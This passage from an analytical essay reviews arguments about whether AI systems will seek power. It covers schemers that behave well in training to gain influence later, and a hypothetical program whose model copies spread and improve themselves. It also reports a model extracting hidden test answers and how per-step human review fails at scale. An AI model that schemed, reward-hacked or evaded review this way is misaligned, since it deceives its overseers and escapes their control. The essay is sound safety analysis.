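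| 90% chance, but inhibition is 55 | −0.5 | 10 | Keeps her job |
| 90% chance, but satisfaction is 35 | 31 | 35 | Keeps her job |

With the original attitudes, she steals once her chance of success, $p$, is above two-thirds. Optimization power matters here because it raises $p$. If we rank outcomes by how much money she ends up with, a better hacker is more likely to reach a high-ranked outcome that would almost never occur otherwise. Her skill doesn't make her want the money, though.

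A hacker who knows many ways into the system may find one that requires no lying, so greater optimization power can also reduce the effect of her inhibitions without changing them. Carlsmith distinguishes having a high chance of success, which makes an AI's aversion to failure irrelevant, from having a wide choice of methods, which lets the AI avoid those it is averse to. He expects the two to usually go together.

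Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI with both advantages to an extreme degree. If an AI can take over the world easily and in many ways, $p$ is close to 1 and $I$ may be close to 0. The AI then needs to prefer having taken over only slightly to its best alternative. Nick Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to make extra sure that it has succeeded.

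A small risk of failure changes this. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of ending with people shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip. Even if a successful takeover would guarantee that the paperclip exists, attempting one would lower the chance from 99.9% to 99%, so the AI would do better not to attempt one.

A theorem supports the same emphasis on the chance of success. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results. Under some definitions of this kind, an expected utility maximizer with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. But Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions.

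Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In a "veto" position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In a "boost" position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/12.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with a veto | Chance with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: only one outcome is bad | 1 | 11/12 |
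| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the other prefers the boost, so an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't predict which position it will choose. But no expected utility maximizer would rather be in another position than have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be much less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

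The result assumes no knowledge of the agent's preferences, so the agent is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. Developers who train AI systems to avoid seeking power are trying to make that assumption false.

Thorstad adds that the later premises of the argument require an AI to seek power to a catastrophic degree. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't disempower humanity to make people drink more of it. Thorstad describes two ways misalignment could be severe enough. The AI could care far too little about human disempowerment (very low inhibition, in the employee's terms), or it could value some other goal so much that more of it would outweigh the disempowerment (very high ambition).

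Readers of the 2024 essay disagreed mainly about satisfaction. One argued that an AI could sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, without the losses and risks of a war. Another expected an AI with values unlike ours to see almost no value in any peaceful alternative. These two readers could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about how well the AI plans.

### Which conditions hold by default

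| Condition | Property it needs | Carlsmith's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can plan | Agentic planning, as an ability | Expected by default, and current agents have it at least weakly |
| Planning drives its behaviour | Consequentialist cognition, in the case at hand | The same |
| It carries the plan out | Goal-directedness for as long as the plan lasts | The same |
| It considers going rogue | None: it needs a broad world model and search | The ability is expected by default, but harder to judge in current agents |
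| It cares about outcomes | None: it needs outcome-focused motivation | Expected by default, and current agents have it at least weakly |
| It cares far enough ahead | None | Hard to judge, but likely for some tasks |
| Its incentives favour power overall | None, but optimization power raises its chance of success | Much less clear, even for superintelligent AI |

Carlsmith expects most of the conditions about agency and motives to hold because developers are trying to build systems that meet them. A good artificial employee would make plans, stick to them and care whether the project succeeds. Agents have since completed week-long tasks, which makes it harder to doubt that AI can do the first three things in the table.

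Whether AIs will have long-term goals is less certain. Some jobs, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow over five years, require an AI to look years ahead. But few customers want an AI to make as much money as possible over all time, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls this part of the classic arguments generally weak. Long-term motives might still arise by accident, for instance if an AI interpreted "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

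Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a broader argument for such accidents. They expect an AI to have many different preferences, at least one of which can never be fully satisfied and so always gives the AI a use for more resources. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that an AI might have only a few preferences, and that even if one of them favoured taking over the world, the AI's inhibitions and failure aversion could outweigh it.

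The six premises of the 2021 argument also depend on different properties. The first two concern whether people can and will build systems with agentic planning. Premise 3, that it will be hard to build useful systems that never seek power, is mainly about motives. Premise 4 requires some deployed system to meet all seven conditions at once. Premise 5 depends heavily on optimization power, because the AI has to overcome human resistance. Premise 6 is a judgment about what would be lost, so it requires none of the four properties.

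Restating a premise can change which property it requires. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. One of its preconditions, called goal-directedness, is that some AI systems will keep pursuing their goals for a long time. A thermostat can do that without planning, so evidence for this precondition would not be enough to establish agentic planning.

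### Multiplying the conditions

Treating several conditions as one can greatly change a risk estimate. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, leaves out two of the conditions and combines the two about motives.

| Method | Can plan | Planning drives behaviour | Long-term outcome motives | Incentives favour power | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "agentic" condition | 0.95 | Not asked | Not asked | 0.2 | 0.19 |
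| Separate conditions | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.076 |
| Separate conditions with a shared cause | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

In the first row, someone asks whether a future system will be "agentic", thinks of how well models plan, and gives a probability of 0.95. That answer treats plan-driven behaviour and long-term motives as certain, and the total is two and a half times the total in the second row.

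Splitting the conditions can cause the opposite error. Each number after the first should be the chance that a condition holds in systems that already meet the earlier ones. If someone instead estimated the 0.8 and 0.5 separately, for advanced systems in general, multiplying them could make the total too low. For example, if every system with long-term outcome motives also planned well and acted on its plans, half of all systems would meet the first three conditions, and the correct total would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, not 0.076.

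A shared cause can also raise the individual estimates. Developers who reward agents for results on long tasks may produce planning ability, plan-driven behaviour and some concern for outcomes together. Someone who expects this training to become standard might choose the numbers in the third row. In that case, the single "agentic" condition gives a total about a third too high, while the separate estimates in the second row give about half the correct total.

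Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* illustrates the problem with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so the estimates for later stages should have been higher.

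People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Seven conditions at 0.8 each give 0.21, but splitting each condition in two and assigning 0.8 to every part gives 0.04. In the same post, Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he wanted to see more examples of how useful the method was before anyone called it a fallacy.

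The product also covers only one route to power-seeking. An AI might come to value power for its own sake because power was useful during training. It could then seek power without caring about any further outcome, and the chance of this would have to be added to the product. Carlsmith sets such cases aside because they depend on more specific claims about what AI systems learn to want.

The number of systems also matters, because premise 4 requires only that *some* of them seek power. If ten systems each had an independent 7.6% chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one did would be about 55%. Systems trained in similar ways are likely to be safe or dangerous together, which would bring the figure closer to 7.6%.

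Every row of the table gives 0.2 for the incentives, so no total is above 0.2. If an AI could take over the world easily and in many ways, someone might raise the incentives figure to 0.9, which would increase the third row's total from 0.14 to 0.65. If that figure stayed at 0.2, even complete certainty about the other three conditions would raise the third row's total only to 0.2.

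## Confusions that make the risk look greater than shown

An estimate of the risk can also go wrong before any numbers are assigned, if a word changes meaning between premises. Such arguments can be persuasive because each premise is true in some sense of the word. Pointing out the change doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since better premises may support it. Critics have found this fault at several points in the case for AI risk.

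### Two kinds of goal-directedness

Grace's charge concerns the word "goal-directed". With its two meanings written out, the argument runs:

1. Markets and training favour *goal-directed* AI, meaning AI that tends to bring about the results people want from it.
2. *Goal-directed* superhuman AI would be disastrous with almost any goal, meaning AI that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal.
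3. So markets and training favour AI that would be disastrous with almost any goal.

The second premise is plausible for an expected utility maximizer, since almost anything it could control might raise its utility a little. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being such a maximizer, which includes every real machine and every person. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat, to a slightly better one that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68°F by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire.

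Grace calls the house-tidying machine a "weak pseudo-agent". It doesn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, and none of its reflexes leads it to think about improving itself, so nothing pushes it toward building a mining empire.

Customers might not want systems at the maximizer end either. They pay for goal-directedness because it saves them from working out each step themselves, and a weak pseudo-agent saves them part of that work. If maximizers do terrible damage when their goals are slightly wrong, they will presumably also do smaller damage that annoys their owners. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable level of agency is therefore probably well below the maximum, although it may be higher than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other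 than the owners.

Grace also argues that the forces pushing AI systems toward goal-directedness have finite strength. We can know that such a force exists without knowing how far it will move AI systems in ten years, or how far they would have to move to become dangerous. Even an AI that tries to make its preferences coherent may make no progress. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still run in a circle, from apples through bananas, oranges and pears back to apples.

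If AI systems can have one kind of goal-directedness without the other, Grace expects a world in which some try to make Walmart profitable and others try to win elections for the Democrats. These systems would plan and forecast, but they wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because people in those jobs don't behave that way. In 2022, Grace also imagined that demand might be mainly for systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do. That now looks less likely, since companies sell agents that work for days on their own, though such agents could still be far from maximizers.

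Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, repair the argument by using "goal-directed" throughout to mean that a system fairly reliably achieves some objective. They argue that the danger grows with the difficulty of the objective. A car that drives itself across town can be goal-directed and harmless. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't do must find new and strange ways to achieve its objective, which weak pseudo-agents don't do. Jenner and Treutlein expect most of those ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives, partly because of competition. For example, winning an election by placing advertisements well becomes harder for an AI when the other party has one too.

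This removes the ambiguity, but the argument now depends on the claim about routes. A program that searches only among molecules might find a cancer drug no chemist would have thought of, but seizing a laboratory is not among the options it searches. The claim is more plausible for an AI that can consider any action in the world, but even then the outcome depends on what the AI counts against a plan. Jenner and Treutlein agree that safe routes should exist, but say that nobody yet knows how to build AI that would take them when the objective is hard enough. Grace's objection therefore shows that the original argument doesn't support its conclusion, not that the conclusion is false, and the repaired version applies only to systems with very difficult objectives.

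### How wrong a goal has to be

The meaning of "misaligned" can also shift, from having a slight flaw, such as overvaluing green tea, to having a goal bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence supports only the claim that AI will be misaligned in the weaker sense. In one example, an agent lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

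Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When GPT-4o was told that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood limits the instruction didn't state. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do, since an agent can know that a shortcut is unwelcome and still take it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers in METR's tests.

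Whether a small error in an AI's goal matters depends on what "small" means. Let $U(s)$ be how good a state of the world $s$ really is, and $V(s)$ the value the AI gives it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the best state and $s'$ is the one the AI chooses, then

$$U(s')\ge V(s')-\varepsilon\ge V(s^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

If an AI scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and its scores never differ from people's own by more than 1 point, the outcome it chooses will be at most 2 points worse for people than the best one it could have chosen, however powerful it is. Jenner and Treutlein accept this kind of result. They worry about an AI whose values are nearly right in situations that people can easily understand but far off in others, because a powerful AI could move the world into those other situations.

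Grace uses faces as a counterexample to the claim that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators almost never do, so perhaps AI can learn human values just as well. This is encouraging about typical cases, but generating a typical face is easier to get right than searching for the image that scores highest on a learned measure of "face", and that image may not look like a face at all. The claim is false if the error is small everywhere, but if the error is small only in training, the claim needs an argument about what happens elsewhere.

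### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find an ambiguity in what they take to be the standard argument:

1. *Superintelligent* AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *intelligence* can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think it concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, whereas the first premise concerns general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to reconsider goals. They accept both premises on these readings, but then the premises can't be combined into one argument. If "intelligence" means the general kind throughout, an AI might think about its bizarre goal and give it up, as a person could. If it means the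 instrumental kind throughout, it is hard to see why the AI would escape control. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding means to its goal but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only what happens on the board.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An AI that took over the world would need the general's kind of ability. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved program that still wants only to win at Go. In the usual story, it realizes that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but it never realizes that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its insight would stop there.

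In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the program wouldn't stop. It could consider every thought that a human can, but considering a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder, for instance, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false. The program could also work out what humans mean by "better" and agree that keeping promises is better in that sense, but it would have no reason to care about being better in that sense.

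The same reasoning applies to changing goals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer switches. The maximizer then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

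Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. That could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all of this is true but gives it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. Even a perfectly moral AI might not save humanity, because if the true morality is to maximize pleasure, the AI might have to turn human brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

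Häggström's reply repairs the argument as a claim about what is possible, since an AI could plan across the whole world, understand ethics and still not act on it. But the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence *can* go with nearly any goal, which leaves open which goals developers will produce. The reply also works best for an AI with a single explicit standard. Häggström attributes people's willingness to rethink their goals to confusion about what they ultimately want. An AI with many conflicting motives might be confused in the same way, and its goals would then be less stable than the paperclip maximizer's. The argument therefore still supports the claim that superintelligent AI *could* be dangerous, but more evidence or argument is needed to show that it probably will be. Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design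 or use it badly.

### From strong training to a model with its own goal

Another argument uses "optimizer" in two senses. Its premises are that training is a powerful optimizer and that powerful optimizers push the world toward their goals, and its conclusion is that a strongly trained model will push the world toward a goal. This confuses selection with control, because selecting a model through training doesn't by itself give the model a goal, any more than an engineer's careful selection gives a bottle cap one.

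*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds a more careful argument on this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The paper calls a trained model that fits this definition a "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), or inner optimizer.

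The inner optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. In training, the agent would earn the same reward whether its objective was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent whose objective was to reach something red might skilfully navigate to a chair.

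A simple model shows when training might favour inner search. An environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend them on tuning the model's reactions, in which case the $N$ situations have to share them. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on giving the model a search ability that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation the model meets. The best choice is

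$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

To illustrate, let $P$ be 900 and let the cost $f(x)$ be $x^2$ (both invented):

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuned reactions in each | Bits from the model's own search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training does best to prepare nearly everything in advance when there are two situations, and to put everything into search when there are sixty. They stress that the toy model's assumptions are questionable. Real situations have much in common, so an AI model can reuse its stored reactions. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never produce a search ability that is useless until most of it is in place. If developers penalize slow answers, that also favours stored reactions over search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions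 that produce inner optimizers were very poorly understood.

Later writers don't always keep these reservations. *Institutional AI* (2026) says similar pressures make inner optimizers likely in capable systems. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is more cautious. It explains that a model can do better by searching for an answer than by memorizing one for each situation, even when it learns only to predict the next word. It also says that nothing guarantees the model's objective will match the training objective.

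Bush and colleagues found planning in their Sokoban agent, which supports the first half of the argument, but the agent's plans were only about moving boxes in the game.

An explicit inner objective may not be enough to make a system pursue that objective in the world. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital's planning program that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the lowest. With enough candidates, it might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. That would be bad for the patients, but the program wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because its scoring rule responds to features of plans that led to past lawsuits. The example shows that searching for the best-scoring plan isn't the same as consequentialist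 cognition about the world, though it doesn't cover an AI that scores plans by accurately forecasting their effects on the world. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

A system probably doesn't need to search through options using an explicit objective to be dangerous. Critics of defining optimizers by this kind of search noted that people usually weigh only a few options and may have no explicit objective anywhere in their brains, yet people can be dangerous. A small network that heads for the nearest key does no searching either, but it can still go after keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. In the same discussion, one member of Hubinger's team was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimizers in this sense, but kept the claim that a trained system's goals can differ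 from what its training rewarded.

More recent work asks which motives would survive training, whatever the mechanism. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward depends on the tests its code passes and on a score from another model. It identifies three types of motive that could earn the maximum reward:

- A **fitness-seeker** wants reward itself, or something closely tied to doing well in training.
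- A **schemer** wants something else in the long term, such as paperclips, and does well so that developers will deploy it and give it influence.
- A **kludge** has a collection of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour, such as passing tests in one context and flattering the user in another.

The three can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, so developers can't tell from high reward which one they have. Kludges may not last, partly because new tasks keep exposing gaps in them. Whenever an agent knows what would score well but has no narrow motive to do it, training strengthens any broader motive that would lead it to do so. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and one narrow motive for each could be enough. Training also doesn't reach the maximum possible reward. Many models seem to finish training without learning some kinds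 of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. That is some evidence that broader motives are developing, though Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers in many ways. So although strong training doesn't guarantee a goal-seeking model, training on varied, difficult tasks may still produce one. It would remain unclear which goal that model would seek.

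### The goal slot and the engine

Discussions of what an AI might want often picture its mind as a "goal slot" attached to an engine, which contains the world model, reasoning and other abilities and pursues whatever is in the slot. This picture encourages people to use "goal" in two senses within one argument. A model that performs well has a goal in the sense that a goal predicts its behaviour. The contents of the slot are a goal in a different sense, a part that could be replaced while the engine stayed the same. The conclusion that a model that performs well could have almost any goal depends on treating these two senses as the same.

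Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* calls a system "clean" if its goals, beliefs and abilities can easily be separated, and "messy" if its goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that can't easily be divided this way. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, which suggests a general ability to plan, but they also take a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. An experienced bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about every trade, though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency markets.

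Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would be distracted by horror and would handle the animals too gently, so motive can affect performance even when ability is equal. Similarly, a schemer that performs a task only to gain power later might do it worse than a model that wants to do it, and training would then favour the second model. The effect has limits, since some spies work very effectively for governments they despise.

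The slot picture also supports a "counting argument" for expecting schemers. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more possible schemers and training is likely to find one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly all the functions that fit those 992 give wrong answers elsewhere. By this reasoning, the network shouldn't be able to add, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

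The comparison shows that the number of possible goals is poor evidence of what training will produce. It doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, because training could favour them for some other reason. Belrose and Pope also argue that a general engine is inefficient, since it has to keep information that is useless for the current goal but might help with another. That is a good reason to expect specialised systems for narrow tasks, but it is less convincing for AI trained to do almost any job, which has to accept new tasks all the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues even found something like a slot for the current step of a programming task, though that slot may not hold the motives that determine whether the model follows its instructions.

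Carlsmith suspects that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness. A helpful assistant can rely largely on good habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power, and it has to be ready to stop when the time comes. Someone who infers that a helpful model might be a schemer is therefore assuming more about its mind than its helpfulness shows.

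A well-behaved model could still be dangerous if the slot picture is wrong. People have messy motivations and still seek power. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed, but when it did, it was for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others, so an AI may not need a single goal in a single slot to scheme.

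## Confusions that make the risk look smaller than shown

Reassuring arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way, by using one word in two senses or treating a fact about one property as proof about another. Correcting these errors doesn't show that AI is dangerous. The corrections range from restoring a large part of the power-seeking argument to restoring almost none of it.

### "It only predicts text"

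A language model's training objective, its behavior after training, and the mechanism that produces that behavior are different things. The common argument that a language model has no goals because it learned to predict the next token conflates them.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts similar arguments against crediting language models with beliefs or consciousness. Some appeal to the model's training and others to its mechanism. Some conclude that a mental state is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, and others that the model can't have the state at all. Applied to goals, the four combinations might look like this:

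| Starting point | Goals are superfluous | Goals are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It learned to predict text, which explains everything it writes | Only another kind of history, such as having to survive, can produce goals |
| Mechanism | Each word is just a successful prediction of the next token | It only multiplies matrices, and matrices want nothing |

Training explains how a model came to behave as it does, but goals can still help predict what it will do next. Natural selection explains why animals seek food, for example, and "it wants food" is still a good way to predict where a hungry animal will go. The argument that a model can't have goals because it only multiplies matrices would also apply to a chess program, which uses only arithmetic to compare moves by where they lead. And training on text doesn't rule out planning, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a model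 chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) starts from the point that most people who use the phrase "just next token predictors" would not call a model "just a number cruncher", because training set it a task and scored its predictions, which gives the arithmetic a function. The paper argues that the same reasoning should lead them to reject "just next token predictors" too, because functions can change.

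Later training can cause such a change. Suppose 20% of the programmers in a model's training text would fix a certain bug correctly. A model that imitated them perfectly would write the correct fix 20% of the time. If developers then reward the model whenever the program works, that share might rise to 90%. The model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but the probabilities no longer estimate what a programmer would write.

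The reassuring argument that language models can't have goals is stronger for a model that has only learned to predict text, because its training never rewarded it for results. Showing that the argument isn't a proof therefore does little to restore the case for risk. It gives no reason to think that a particular model has goals.

### "It only writes plans"

Carlsmith's definition allows an agentic planner to consist of several parts, none of which is an agentic planner on its own. A model that only writes plans could be one of those parts.

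Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) illustrates this with a story about a text predictor that has better intuition than any human, but no wants, no memory between replies, and only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks the model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a program of a few lines. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

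The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders and sent thousands of emails. But one copy of the model might also have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated, and written code to improve this. Other copies could have added error handling, spread to more computers and set up a shared database, until the whole system was improving itself, even if no copy wanted paperclips.

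Only the model and the program together make plans and act on them. The model estimates that the program could work, which is a small piece of consequentialist cognition, and the program carries out the actions. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous actions possible, and that agents are how the danger becomes real.

That conclusion is too broad. One commenter gave the example of an extraordinarily precise measurement, which might take dangerous abilities to obtain but is only a number on paper. Someone replied that such an output is safe because its domain leaves so little freedom. If so, the danger depends on what an answer can do in the world as well as on how good it is. The story also assumes that the copies follow whatever instructions the program gives them. A model that refused to write harmful code would stop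 many branches of the process, although Veedrac notes that only one branch has to survive.

People can also carry out a model's plans. In a variation on the paperclip story, the model only advises a company that is building a paperclip factory. The company ends up with self-replicating nanotechnology, which could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions.

One critic of Carlsmith's framework goes further and supposes that people supply all the strategy. An intelligence agency might have an AI that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no plans of its own. The agency's staff would choose the targets, decide when to hide, and respond to countermeasures. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency either, and people did the years of planning behind it. The critic argues that a few people with a much more capable tool could permanently disempower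 everyone else, perhaps years before any AI could do so by itself.

One objection is that the agency and its AI together have all the properties in Carlsmith's first premise, so the example supports his argument. The critic replies that dividing these properties between people and an AI still matters in practice. Laws and access controls can restrict the people, communication between the staff and the AI leaves traces, and a person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

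What changes most between these arrangements is who decides to act and what happens when somebody wants to stop:

| Arrangement | Who decides to act | If somebody wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a plan that nobody uses | Nobody | There is nothing to stop |
| A person carries out a model's plan | The person | The person can stop, but may not want to |
| A program runs whatever the model writes | Nobody, after the program starts | Somebody has to find and end every copy |
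| An agent pursues a long-term goal of its own | The agent | The agent may have a reason to resist |

Human approval of each step gives less protection as the number of steps grows. Suppose that one in 100 of the steps a model proposes is dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous step gets through is about 10% in a job of 200 steps and over 99% in a job of 10,000. An agent with its own goal would be even harder to review, since it could choose steps the reviewer was likely to miss, whereas a text predictor has no such reason to get its plan past a reviewer. Veedrac accepts this difference and agrees that it is easier to avoid doing dangerous things when no agent is involved.

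The objection that models only write plans therefore does little to weaken Carlsmith's first premise, because it is easy to connect a model to software that acts. His third and fourth premises also require the power-seeking to come from problems with the system's objectives. Veedrac's program could meet that condition, because its only instruction is to get paperclips and it contains no limits. The intelligence agency example could not meet it, because the agency's staff intend to gain power. That danger may be just as great, but making the AI's own motives safe would not remove it.

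### "It doesn't maximize expected utility"

As Thorstad notes, many arguments that AI systems will seek power assume the systems optimize goals roughly as an expected utility maximizer does, which may not be true. Some people conclude from this that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to real systems at all.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a rough definition that shows where maximization comes in. A strategy is convergent if, for at least 90% of the goals that a reasonably short program could express, it probably holds that

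$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}[U_k\mid\pi]\in X$$

Here $U_k$ is the utility function for one of the goals, $\pi$ is a policy, and $X$ is the set of policies that use the strategy, such as those that gather resources. The formula means that the best policy for the goal is in $X$.

A system doesn't need to calculate expected utility for the conclusion to apply to it. If people can't find a better way for the system to reach its goal than the one it chooses, they can predict it as if it maximized expected utility, whatever happens inside it. It also doesn't need a separate drive to gather resources. Arbital compares this to air travel, where everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, without needing a drive to buy tickets.

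A system might even arrive at the strategy without making forecasts. If its programmers give it more computing power and it then does better, training reinforces whatever behavior led to the extra computing power, so the system repeats that behavior. Arbital therefore holds that reasoning about convergent strategies requires "at least pseudoconsequentialism".

This second route has a serious limit, because training can only reinforce what a system has already done. An agent may learn to ask for more computers because asking has worked, but training can't have rewarded a successful takeover before one has happened. A system that doesn't forecast would have to stumble into a takeover through habits it learned elsewhere, such as working around whatever blocks a task. Those habits could cause real damage, but they are less likely to produce a long, concealed scheme whose early steps bring no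 reward.

The first route applies only if the system is that good at reaching its goal. A program whose chess moves nobody can improve on may be hopeless at gaining money. Arbital also warns that a strategy isn't convergent just because it is useful. A $20,000 flight gets a traveller to San Francisco, but so does a $400 one. Similarly, someone who predicts that an AI will seize resources has to show that seizing them beats trading for them. According to Arbital, it would for a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that nobody opposes, but that assumes much more than a capable AI with goals.

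Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that doesn't depend on maximization. In one of their examples, Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
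|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

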